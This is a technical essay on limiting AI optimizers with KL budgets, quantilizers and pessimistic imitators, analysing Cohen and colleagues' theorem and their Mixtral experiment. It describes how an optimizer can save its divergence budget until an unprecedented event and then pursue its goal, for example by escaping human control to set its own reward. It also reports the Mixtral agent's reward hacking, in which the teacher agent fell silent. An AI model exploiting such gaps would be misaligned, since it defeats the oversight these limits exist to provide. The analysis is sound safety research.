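A KL limit has no cap on the probability ratio, so the corresponding calculation asks how many nats it takes to make a rare event common. Suppose an event has probability $p$ under the reference and probability $a$ under the policy. The policy's divergence is the sum of three parts: the divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability $a$ and one that does so with probability $p$, the divergence inside the event (weighted by $a$), and the divergence outside it (weighted by $1-a$). The last two parts are never negative, and they vanish if the policy leaves the relative probabilities inside and outside the event alone. The lowest possible price is therefore

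$$a\ln\frac{a}{p} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-p} \;\approx\; a\ln\frac{a}{p} + (1-a)\ln(1-a),$$

where the approximation holds when $p$ is tiny. These are the prices in nats:

| Probability under the reference | Raise to 1% | Raise to 10% | Raise to 50% | Make certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 3.91 | 9.21 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 1.06 | 6.21 | 13.82 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 1.75 | 9.67 | 20.72 |

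The KL divergence needed to make an event happen with probability $a$ grows with the logarithm of the event's rarity under the reference distribution, so an event a thousand times rarer adds only $6.9a$ nats. A policy can take a one-in-a-billion action one time in ten with a KL divergence of less than 2 nats.

### One harmful act under two limits

Suppose people never perform some harmful act, but the model gives it probability 0.000001 and it has the highest proxy reward. A quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ keeps the best-scoring thousandth of the model's distribution and multiplies its probabilities by 1,000. The harmful act is in that thousandth, so its probability rises to 0.001. The quantilizer's divergence from the model is $\ln 1000$, about 6.91 nats.

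An optimizer with the same KL budget of 6.91 nats can perform the act 55 percent of the time if the act's proxy reward is far above everything else. Its KL divergence from the reference is $0.55 \times \ln 550{,}000 + 0.45 \times \ln 0.45 = 7.27 - 0.36 = 6.91$ nats. The two policies therefore have the same KL divergence from the same model but differ by a factor of 550 in how often they do harm. If the reference were the true human distribution, which gives the act zero probability, neither policy would ever perform it, because any multiple of zero is zero and giving the act any positive probability would make the KL divergence infinite.

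The optimizer may often choose a harmful act even if its proxy reward is only slightly higher than that of the best ordinary actions. Suppose the best 1 percent of the model's ordinary actions have a proxy reward of 10, the rest have 0, and the harmful act has 11. The optimizer can use 4.61 nats of its budget to choose only the best ordinary actions, and the rest to perform the harmful act about 32 percent of the time. Its average reward is then 10.32, about 3 percent higher than the quantilizer's 10.001.

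A better model helps the quantilizer far more than it helps the KL-limited optimizer. The next table varies the probability that the model gives the act, again with the act's proxy reward far above the others.

| Model's probability for the act | Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | Optimizer with 6.91 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 55% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 36.5% |
| 1 in $10^{12}$ | 1 in a billion | 27% |
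| 1 in $10^{20}$ | 1 in $10^{17}$ | 16% |
| 0 | never | never |

Making the model a thousand times more accurate about the act cuts the quantilizer's rate of harm by a factor of a thousand, but it cuts the optimizer's by only about a third. The optimizer's rate depends mostly on whether the model gives the act a probability of exactly zero, which a network with a softmax output never does.

### Close to the model and far from people

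The policy's divergence from people has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,h) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,m) + \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{m(a)}{h(a)}.$$

The optimized policy's KL divergence from people is the sum of its divergence from the model and the model's overstatement of each action's log-probability, averaged over the actions the policy chooses. A KL limit controls the first term, but nothing in the objective limits the second. Suppose people perform a harmful act once in a billion times and the model gives it a probability of one in a million. When the model itself acts, this mistake adds about 0.000006 nats to its divergence from people. When the optimized policy performs the act 55 percent of the time, the same mistake adds 3.8 nats, because the average is now mostly over the one action where the model is badly wrong.

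Cohen and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, a proposed policy and a trusted one can each be within $\varepsilon$ nats of a base model while the proposed policy's divergence from the trusted one is infinite. Distances on a map don't behave like this, since two towns that are each within ten kilometers of a third are within twenty kilometers of each other. The proof generalizes the earlier example of an action that people never take but that the model and the policy both take with probability 0.005. Replacing 0.005 with $\varepsilon/2$ (or with one half, if $\varepsilon$ is above 1) keeps the trusted policy within $\varepsilon$ nats of the model.

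The divergence can be infinite here even though the forbidden action may be very rare. If both divergences are at most 0.01 nats, the model gives all the forbidden actions together a probability of at most about 1 percent, and a policy within 0.01 nats of the model can raise that to at most about 2.7 percent. Cohen and colleagues call the proposition a quick observation and expect their theorem about unfamiliar situations to be more worrying. The practical danger comes from divergence budgets of several nats, which agents reach quickly when they make many decisions.

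### Many decisions in a row

Suppose a trading agent quantilizes each of 20 orders separately with $q = 0.1$. People place a large sell order one time in ten, selling always has the highest proxy reward, and 20 large sell orders in a row crash the market. If people's orders are independent, they crash the market this way with probability $10^{-20}$. The agent does it every time, so the probability ratio is $10^{20}$ and the divergence is 46 nats, even though the model gives the correct probability for every order. If the model also overstated each order's probability, those errors would multiply the ratio further, as they do with tokens.

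Quantilizing whole sequences of orders with $q = 0.1$ keeps the ratio at 10, so the crash has a probability of at most $10^{-19}$, but it gives up much of the reward. Suppose the reward at each of the 20 steps independently follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Quantilizing every step with $q = 0.1$ raises the total by about 35. Quantilizing whole sequences raises it by 7.8, because good and bad steps mostly cancel within a sequence, so the best tenth of the totals is not far above the average. A designer could instead quantilize every step with $q = 0.89$, which discards only the worst 11 percent of actions, so that the ratios multiply to 10 over the episode. The total then rises by 4.2.

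Whole sequences are also harder to sample. The agent must find out how each one would turn out before it chooses, either by trying them somewhere safe or by predicting their outcomes with a model of the world, which can have its own errors.

KL budgets also accumulate across steps. Cohen and colleagues treat an agent's life as one long episode and measure its KL divergence from the reference under the worst observations it might receive. With a budget of 10 nats for a thousand steps, the policy can behave exactly like the reference for 999 of them and use all 10 nats on the remaining one. That is enough to raise the probability of an action on that step from one in a million to 76 percent.

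Forbidding the policy to save up divergence for later steps helps less than one might expect. With a strict limit of 0.01 nats at every step, the policy can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million act to about 0.16 percent per step. If the act is available at all thousand steps, the policy has a 79 percent chance of performing it at least once. A quantilizer that diverges by the same 0.01 nats per step has $q = 0.99$, and its chance of performing the act during the episode is 0.1 percent, hardly more than the model's. However, that quantilizer can multiply the probability of a harm that needs the whole sequence by up to about 22,000, so the better limit depends on whether one act or a long course of action does the damage.

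One way to avoid the multiplication is to quantilize only once. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states, such as a robot whose reward is inflated in the shower. Their agent wanders at random until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those where the observed reward was above a threshold, goes there and stays. They prove that its average loss approaches zero as the share of corrupt states shrinks. For example, suppose that true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one state in a hundred is corrupt, and the threshold is 0.9. About a tenth of the states are then uncorrupted and above the threshold, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most about one in ten. The method is unsuitable where a single visit can be disastrous, because the agent must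 first visit every state.

### Quantilal control

Taylor examined repeated independent games in which reward and cost add up. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, studies a more general setting, a Markov decision process, where each action affects which state comes next. Each state has a known reward and an unknown, nonnegative penalty whose average under the reference policy is at most 1. The agent must choose the policy with the best guaranteed result, which Kosoy treats as a game against an adversary who sets the penalties.

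The adversary's best move is easy to find. Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that the policy spends in state $s$, with later moments counting for less, and let $Z_\sigma(s)$ be the same share for the reference. The adversary does most damage by putting the entire penalty on the state where $Z_\pi(s)/Z_\sigma(s)$ is largest. The agent therefore maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z_\pi}[R] - \eta\,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)},$$

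where $R$ is the reward and $\eta$ says how heavily to weigh the unknown penalty. The limit applies to time spent in each state instead of to the product of ratios along a path, so it does not weaken as the number of decisions grows.

Kosoy had already shown how to approximate the best policy efficiently and now shows how to compute it exactly with a linear program. The unknowns are the guaranteed value and the share of time spent taking each action in each state. The shares must be non-negative, add up to one, agree with how the environment moves between states, and be zero in every state that the reference never visits. For each state that it does visit, the guaranteed value can't exceed the average reward minus $\eta$ times that state's ratio. The program can be solved in polynomial time. In each state, the policy then takes each action in proportion to its share of the time spent there.

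Whether this catches the 20 sell orders depends on what counts as a state. If the state includes the number of sell orders in a row, the reference rarely reaches 20, so the ratio there is enormous and the policy avoids it. If the state holds only today's prices, the method cannot distinguish the twentieth order from the first.

A learned reference weakens the method in two ways. First, a model with a softmax output gives every reachable state some share of its time, so the constraint against visiting states the reference never visits no longer excludes any of them. Second, the penalty depends only on the largest ratio. If the reward in some harmless state is high enough for the policy to raise that state to 1,000 times its usual share, the policy can raise a harmful state to the same ratio without increasing the penalty. If the model visits the harmful state 0.0001 percent of the time when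 people never do, the policy can then visit it 0.1 percent of the time, as often as the quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ performed the harmful act.

### A maximizer with a few bits of choice

Critics have objected that a quantilizer amounts to a maximizer with a short output. Suppose the strategies are computer programs and the reference picks programs by random bits. A maximizer limited to $n$ bits picks one of at most $2^{n+1}$ programs, so a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-n}$ (up to a constant factor) keeps only programs that score at least as well as the maximizer's choice. Conversely, a maximizer can use a fixed pseudo-random list of samples from the reference. A sample from the top $2^{-n}$ will almost certainly appear within a few times $2^n$ entries, and its position on the list takes only slightly more than $n$ bits. A quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ thus gets about as much proxy reward as a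 maximizer with 10 bits. On this argument, doubts about whether restricting an AI's output makes it safe also apply to quantilizing.

The argument holds for proxy reward but leaves out harm, which depends on where the samples come from. Among random programs, a particular destructive program 20 bits long has a probability of about one in a million, so a quantilizer with a small enough $q$ will select it. If the samples come from people who would never run the program, a quantilizer won't select it at any $q$. But if a learned model gives the act a probability of one in a million, 20 bits of selection are enough to choose it. A KL limit also differs from a quantilizer in how the bits are distributed across choices. A quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ uses 10 bits on every choice, whereas the KL-limited optimizer uses 19 bits on the harmful act 55 percent of the time and slightly below zero the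 rest of the time, for an average of 10.

MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer that might instead lower cancer rates by giving people another fatal illness first. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if the plan is very unlikely under its reference distribution. A reference distribution that contains no information about people doesn't offer this protection. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes decision rules that include quantilizing from a uniform distribution over outcomes.

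A reader of the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* asks whether a superintelligence could generate thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. This would work if the quantilizer picked uniformly from a list, because the variations would crowd out the good options. When the reference distribution assigns the probabilities, the variations share the probability it gives to actions of that kind, so adding more of them doesn't raise the total. If the reference is a learned model, this defense works only to the extent that the model gets that total right, and each variation is another action to which it might assign too much probability.

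The same reader suggests choosing from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the top tenth. The ratio would still be capped at 10, and this would exclude the harmful act in the worked example, because it ranks first. But it would also exclude the best legitimate actions, and it would still allow a harmful act at the 90th percentile.

Human behavior must also stay the same while the optimizer selects from it. A discussion under Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization* gives the example of a school that hires at random from teachers whose pupils score above a cutoff. This works as long as the pool contains only a fixed amount of faked performance. If every teacher learns to coach for the test, the school learns little from scores above the cutoff.

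A very accurate model of one person in one situation may predict a single action with near certainty, which leaves a quantilizer few alternatives to that action except the model's errors. Suppose the model assigns 99.8 percent probability to the usual action, 0.1 percent to real alternatives and 0.1 percent to errors. If the alternatives and errors all have a higher proxy reward than the usual action, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses a real alternative 10 percent of the time and an error another 10 percent. One proposed remedy is to vary the circumstances slightly, for instance by reordering the options or changing what the person has just been thinking about, and to use the resulting distribution of predicted actions as the reference. This gives the quantilizer more real variation to choose from, but a change that doesn't affect most decisions can make some worse.

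### Quantilizing demonstrations in practice

Carey tested quantilizers that were learned models. To build one, Carey ranked whole recorded episodes by proxy reward, kept the top fraction $q$, and trained a network to predict the human player's action at each moment of those episodes. The imitator was the same network trained on all the episodes. The networks for Mountain Car and Hopper had two layers of 20 units, and Video Pinball used a larger image-processing network. Carey compared $q$ values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each agent.

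The experimenter produced the 901 Mountain Car runs by playing the game by hand. Carey and a student volunteer produced the Hopper runs in about four hours, and the pinball games came from a public collection of Atari play. In Mountain Car and Hopper, a smaller $q$ gave more proxy reward, as the theory predicts, but pinball showed no clear trend. Quantilization improved substantially on the imitator's true reward only in Hopper, and only at $q = 0.01$. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks therefore holds against the reinforcement learners, but against plain imitation it holds in only one task of three.

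The shortage of data probably explains some of this, since the smallest $q$ left the network only 9 of the Mountain Car runs and about 4 of the pinball games to learn from. Lowering $q$ allows more optimization but also leaves fewer examples, so the reference becomes less accurate while the cap on its errors becomes looser.

The Hopper agents also departed from the definition in a way that removes the cap. Three networks predicted whether the human would push each joint backward, forward or not at all, and the agent used the average of the predicted movements. If people push a joint hard forward half the time and hard backward half the time, the average is no push at all, which they may never do. Carey's theorem gives no guarantee for a policy that takes an action the demonstrators never take. The quantilizer still did best in this task, which is evidence that the method can work where the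 guarantee doesn't apply.

Training on single moments also weakens the limit. The ranking covers whole episodes, but the network learns only which action follows which situation, so it can join the opening of one good run to the ending of another, producing an episode that no human played. The experiments compared average scores in games where the worst result was a poor score, so they couldn't show how a quantilizer treats an act that people never perform but to which the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability.

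Carey writes that Mishra and colleagues independently arrived at quantilization in 2017 as a way of planning inside a learned model of the world. The proxy reward for a plan is the result the model predicts. A planner that searches too hard finds plans that seem to work only because the model is wrong. Choosing from the better part of a reference distribution limits how far the planner can exploit those errors.

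## Imitation in unfamiliar situations: the Bayesian imitator result and its proposed repair

Better learning methods would remove some of the surplus probability that an optimizer exploits, but Cohen and colleagues prove that even an idealized predictor, far better than any real one, can be exploited. Their imitator averages over every computable hypothesis about how trusted people behave. Whenever something happens for the first time, the imitator must give some probability to plans those people would never follow. An optimizer can adopt such a plan while adding only a limited number of nats to its KL divergence from the imitator, and more human data hardly increases that number.

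### Description length and Solomonoff induction

The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an object is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it, written $K$. A million zeros have a short description, because a short program can print a zero a million times. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. For an event $E$, $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that determines whether $E$ has happened.

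A Bayesian imitator starts with many hypotheses about the demonstrator, the person or people it is imitating. Each hypothesis $\nu$ gives a probability to every possible next action, given everything that has happened so far, and has a weight $w(\nu)$. When the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Its own prediction is the weighted average

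$$\xi(a \mid \text{past}) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid \text{past})\,\nu(a \mid \text{past}).$$

Solomonoff induction, developed by Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, is Bayesian prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. A hypothesis whose program is $\ell$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. No computer can calculate the predictions exactly, though longer computation gives better approximations. Cohen and colleagues treat Solomonoff induction as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate its preference for short programs.

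### The theorem

In Cohen and colleagues' setting, trusted people take the first actions in one long episode of $m$ steps, and an agent takes the rest. The agent maximizes a utility function $U_m$, which serves as the proxy reward and scores whole histories between 0 and 1. An event $E$ is any set of histories, such as those in which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. $E$ is unprecedented if it has not happened before.

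Suppose an unprecedented event happens at time $t$, after the history $x$. Theorem 1 covers every utility function, every such event, and every target value $v$ below the best expected utility the agent could achieve. For each of these, there is a policy $\pi$ that achieves more than $v$ and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) < \big[d + K(U_m) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(x))\big]\ln 2,$$

where $\xi(x)$ is the probability the predictor gave to the history and $d$ is a constant. The paper prints the bound with a division by log 2 instead of a multiplication. That version is also true but about twice as loose, and the last inequality in the proof supports the tighter one.

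An agent can therefore pursue nearly any goal almost optimally while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator within 0.69 nats for each bit it takes to describe the goal, the event and one number. This bound does not depend on how many steps remain or on how safely the trusted people behaved.

### The proof, step by step

The proof starts with a program that searches through policies until it finds one, $\pi^*$, whose value exceeds $v$. The program needs the utility function and a stopping threshold. It can approximate only the product of a policy's value and the probability of the history, so the threshold is $v\,\xi(x)$.

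Next, every hypothesis $\nu$ gets a twin $\nu'$. The twin makes the same predictions as $\nu$ until $E$ happens, and from then on it predicts that the demonstrator will follow $\pi^*$. To turn the program for $\nu$ into the program for its twin, a programmer has to add a test for $E$, the search program and a few lines of control code. This takes at most

$$\Delta = d + K(U_m) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(x))$$

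extra bits, so the twin's initial weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.

Before $E$ happens, the two hypotheses give every action the same probability, so the data multiply both weights by the same factor. The ratio between the weights stays the same after any amount of data. When $E$ happens, the twins together hold at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, and they all predict $\pi^*$. For every possible sequence of later actions, therefore,

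$$\xi(\text{actions}) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(\text{actions}).$$

The logarithm of the ratio between $\pi^*$ and the imitator is then at most $\Delta \ln 2$ for every sequence, so its average, the KL divergence, has the same bound.

For example, suppose the demonstrators are careful traders and the event is the first time the exchange closes for a whole day without warning. One hypothesis is that the traders are always careful. A second is that they are careful until the first such closure and then do whatever maximizes their account balance. If the second hypothesis has a program 30 bits longer, its weight is about one billionth of the first's. A million days of careful trading don't change this ratio, because both hypotheses predict them equally well. On the day of the closure, an agent can switch to maximizing its account balance with certainty, at a KL divergence of 20.8 nats from the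 imitator. Continuing to do so adds almost no further divergence, because each such action raises the weight of the second hypothesis.

The agent doesn't need to cause the event. It can save its entire budget by behaving exactly like the reference until something unprecedented happens.

An imitator that samples from its own predictions would follow the twin's plan only about once in a billion such closures. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that imitating humans with a sufficiently advanced learner could cause human extinction, and explain why they think the arguments fail. The danger in Theorem 1 comes from adding an optimizer to the imitator.

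### How large the price is

The constant $d$ covers a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, so Cohen and colleagues consider it small. A utility function that sums the agent's observed rewards also has a very short program. They find the number $v\,\xi(x)$ harder to interpret, and say only that simple patterns in how well the reference predicts could shorten its description.

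A rough calculation gives an upper limit on its size. Suppose the predictor gave the whole history a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. A program can specify this number to within 1 percent with about 47 bits, or 33 nats, using about 7 bits for the leading digits and at most about 40 for the exponent. That is more than the budgets of 10 and 20 nats in Cohen and colleagues' experiment. The number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the history's information content, so a history a thousand times longer adds about 10 bits. Theorem 1 is therefore a warning about large lifetime budgets for agents with long histories. It doesn't prove that a budget of 10 nats is unsafe, although the same behavior might be possible with fewer nats than this calculation gives.

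The theorem also concerns high utility, not harm. To connect the two, Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent could get the maximum reward permanently by escaping human control and setting its own reward, that only unsafe strategies of this kind come close to that maximum, and that the agent is clever enough to find them. If a safe policy could do nearly as well, the policy in the theorem might be harmless.

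### Why more training data barely helps

Human data cannot provide evidence against a twin until its event has happened. More data therefore improve the imitator only as simple events occur, because the simplest event that has never happened then becomes harder to describe, and $K(E)$ rises.

Proposition 2 shows that, as $t$ increases, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event that will occur after time $t$ grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the logarithm of the logarithm of $t$ eventually exceeds it.

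The proof uses the fact that reaching step number $T$ is an event that first happens at step $T$. Its description is about as long as that of the number $T$, and some enormous numbers, such as $10^{100}$, have very short descriptions. At every step, some later step number has a short description, and a 1970 theorem by Zvonkin and Levin gives how fast the shortest such description grows with time.

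The proposition doesn't limit how long the agent has to wait for a simple event that has never happened before. After step $10^{12}$, the next equally simple round number might be $10^{13}$, nine trillion steps later. At most $2^{20}$ events, or about a million, have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, and each can happen for the first time only once. An agent with a limited lifetime will therefore meet fewer unprecedented simple events if its training data already contain most of them. As practical evidence that such events don't run out, Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time despite enormous datasets.

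### The Mixtral experiment

To test whether a real language model leaves similar openings, Cohen and colleagues used the base model of Mixtral-8x7B as the reference. The agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and the same base model writes the student's replies. The agent's reward after each reply is a sentiment score between 0 and 1 from a separate model, DistilBERT. An episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens. A student's cheerfulness is plausibly a sign of good teaching in ordinary conversations, but few people would want a teacher to maximize it.

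The usual method, a fixed KL penalty per token, was hard to tune. Once the agent found a strategy with enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues instead built a KL limit into the agent's network. One output sets how much of the remaining KL budget to use on the next token, and the agent's preferred probabilities are then mixed with Mixtral's in the proportion that uses that amount. During training, they gradually raised the budget for a whole episode from zero to either 10 or 20 nats.

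The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. The 20-nat agent uses much of its budget in the first few turns to establish a pattern in which neither side writes anything. Mixtral then predicts more empty turns, so continuing the pattern uses very little of the budget. The agent also changes from double to single spacing, which fits more rewarded replies into the 256 tokens. The 10-nat budget is too small to change the spacing or ensure empty replies, but the agent uses almost all of it moving toward silence and partly succeeds.

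Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the more strongly optimized of the two policies, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% (±3.6) | 4.0% (±2.2) |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% (±4.1) | 29.0% (±5.1) |
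| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% (±4.3) | 14.3% (±4.0) |

They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. The results therefore show which policies a budget permits when optimization succeeds, but are weaker evidence of how often training will find them.

Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total divergence budgets. Empty teacher replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token had halved. The agent's switch in behavior adds to the total divergence only once, and a longer conversation has more turns after the switch. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track the total divergence of an episode instead of the divergence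 per token.

### What the experiment does and doesn't test

A budget of 10 nats is just enough for an agent to always do something that the reference does with probability $e^{-10}$, or 1 in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 training conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent has probably diverged from the source of the training text by more than 10 nats, even though it stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral.

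This is a guess about a frequency that nobody has measured. The 10-nat agents were also only partly silent, which uses fewer nats than complete silence. For the 20-nat agents, the corresponding frequency is 1 in 485 million, which is even harder to judge by intuition. Web text may also contain blank dialogue worksheets and badly copied transcripts, so Mixtral's estimate of how often a teacher's lines are empty in text might be accurate, even though real teachers rarely behave that way. In that case, the mistake would be using web text as a record of human behavior.

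The experiment supports some of the theory's four steps better than others. The first step is that the imitator assigns non-negligible probability to things the demonstrator would never do, and the evidence for it is the 1 in 22,000 argument. The second is that an optimizer exploits that probability, which can be seen directly in the transcripts. The third is that nearly optimal policies have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues say they haven't verified this, because silence is simple for reasons other than being optimal for the sentiment reward. Computing that reward takes a neural network, so the program for $U_m$ would be long.

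The fourth step is that an imitator is especially unlikely to rule out simple behavior in new situations. Silence is simple, and continuing it added little KL divergence. But the experiment had no unprecedented event, and Cohen and colleagues did not compare familiar situations with unfamiliar ones. Language models' tendency to repeat themselves, which Holtzman and colleagues described in 2019, could explain the low KL divergence without Solomonoff induction. The experiment also did not test Proposition 2, which would require imitators trained on different amounts of data. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

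### The pessimistic imitator

The proposed repair is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns it, instead of the average. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes this imitator for settings where neither the demonstrator nor the environment ever resets. Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents it as a way to limit mesa-optimizers, which are parts of a learned system that pursue goals of their own.

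The imitator first picks out a top set of hypotheses. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of all the hypotheses that are at least as likely, including itself. For each action, the imitator then uses

$$\nu_\alpha(a) = \min_{\nu\,\in\,\text{top set}} \nu(a).$$

These probabilities add up to less than one whenever the hypotheses disagree. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

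Suppose the exchange has just closed, and two hypotheses describe careful traders while a third is a twin.

| | Wait | Sell a little | Sell everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful trader A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Careful trader B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Twin | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum of A and B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Minimum of all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only A and B are in the top set, the imitator asks for help 10 percent of the time. If the twin is also in the set, the imitator always asks. In both cases, "sell everything" has probability zero. An average that gave the twin one billionth of the weight would give that action a probability of one in a billion.

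Let $\mu$ be the true description of the demonstrator, and suppose it is in the top set. The minimum over a set is never more than any one of its members, so $\nu_\alpha(a) \le \mu(a)$ for every action, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

Any policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. A policy with finite divergence from the imitator therefore never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. The ordinary Bayesian average does not guarantee this, because it can give an action more probability than $\mu(a)$.

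The true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times its initial weight. If that weight is one in a thousand and the designers accept a 1 percent risk of dropping the true model from the set, they need $\alpha$ below one in 100,000. The repair only makes the limit as good as one based on the real demonstrator. Even then, a budget of 10 nats would let an optimizer often take an action that the human takes one time in a million.

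### How often it asks for help

Let $\theta_t$ be the probability that the imitator asks at step $t$, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible actions, and $w$ the truth's initial weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

Because the sum of cubes is finite, the imitator asks less and less often over time, though it may never stop completely.

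The right-hand side of the bound is usually enormous. With two actions, an initial weight on the truth of $w = 0.01$, and $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, it is $4.8\times10^{15}$. Since no $\theta_t$ can exceed 1, the bound allows the imitator to ask the demonstrator at every one of its first $4.8\times10^{15}$ steps. The designers must also make $\alpha$ smaller in proportion to $w$, so halving $w$ multiplies the bound by about 16. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this dependence a weakness, and suggest that letting the imitator watch the demonstrator before it acts would usually raise the truth's weight a great deal.

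In their toy example, the imitator asks for help far less often than the bound allows. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four features, such as whether a restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible descriptions of the agent. A client quits once the evidence is more than 100 to 1 against the recommendations following the right probabilities.

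With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and no client ever quit. Clients made requests in only about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4 percent of the recommendations. The theoretical bound for this example is about $2\times10^{50}$. In one case, the most likely hypothesis gave a recommendation a probability of 0.222, but others in the top set gave it probabilities from 0.111 to 0.444, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.111.

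Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound how much more likely a bad event becomes when the imitator acts instead of the demonstrator. As the event's probability under the demonstrator approaches zero, so does its probability under the imitator, but possibly much more slowly. With the two-action numbers above, the bound is uninformative even for a single step unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below roughly $e^{-169{,}000}$. The KL guarantee doesn't depend on this bound and requires only that the true description be in the top set.

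### What the repair costs

Nobody knows how to run the pessimistic imitator at a useful scale. Restricting the hypotheses to programs that run in linear time makes it computable, but there are still far too many to check. Cohen and colleagues therefore have not tested the repair experimentally, and they hope for a major industry effort to build an approximation. The theory also assumes that one of the hypotheses describes the demonstrator exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider this infeasible in many real settings and leave the case of an approximately correct hypothesis to later work.

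An optimizer tied to the pessimistic imitator must also be free not to act. Suppose the imitator would ask for help with probability $\theta$ at some step. A policy that always acts then has a divergence of at least $-\ln(1-\theta)$ at that step, because its action probabilities sum to 1 while the imitator's sum to $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.1 at every step, this is 0.105 nats per step, so a policy with a budget of 10 nats would run out after 95 steps even if it used none of the budget to pursue reward. If $\theta$ is 1, the divergence is infinite. Cohen and colleagues let the optimizer decline to choose an action, and ideally it would then ask a human. They suggest giving zero utility to an interrupted episode, so that the optimizer acts when it can.

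Language makes this harder, because small disagreements accumulate. If the plausible hypotheses disagree about 1 percent of the probability at every token, the chance of finishing a thousand-token answer without asking is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004 percent. With 0.1 percent disagreement, the chance is about 37 percent.

The third drawback is reduced capability. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something people can't do. Another replies that anyone who can extrapolate rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behavior as well. But rewards may generalize further, because people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps toward it. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They expect their method to produce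 performance that is "decently superhuman" and non-catastrophic, but see no way for it to reach the highest levels.

Another reader compares the silent teacher to an adversarial example, an image altered slightly to fool a classifier, and suggests a KL penalty on summaries of the text as well as on its tokens. If the reference distribution over summaries comes from the same reference model, this penalty adds no constraint, because summarizing outputs can't increase a KL divergence. An agent within 10 nats of Mixtral over whole transcripts is already within 10 nats over any summary of them. The proposal could help only if the second reference came from a separate model, trained on summaries of real conversations, that made different errors.

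### Ensembles and consensus sampling

The most obvious approximation replaces the top set with an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, and takes the minimum of their probabilities. The one-line proof requires only that, for each action, at least one member gives a probability no higher than the demonstrator's. But softmax models never give a probability of zero, so an ensemble of them can't meet this condition for an act that people never perform. If one member gives the act a probability of one in a million and another gives one in a billion, taking the minimum raises the KL divergence of a policy that performs it half the time from 6.2 nats to 9.7, which is still within a budget of 10 nats.

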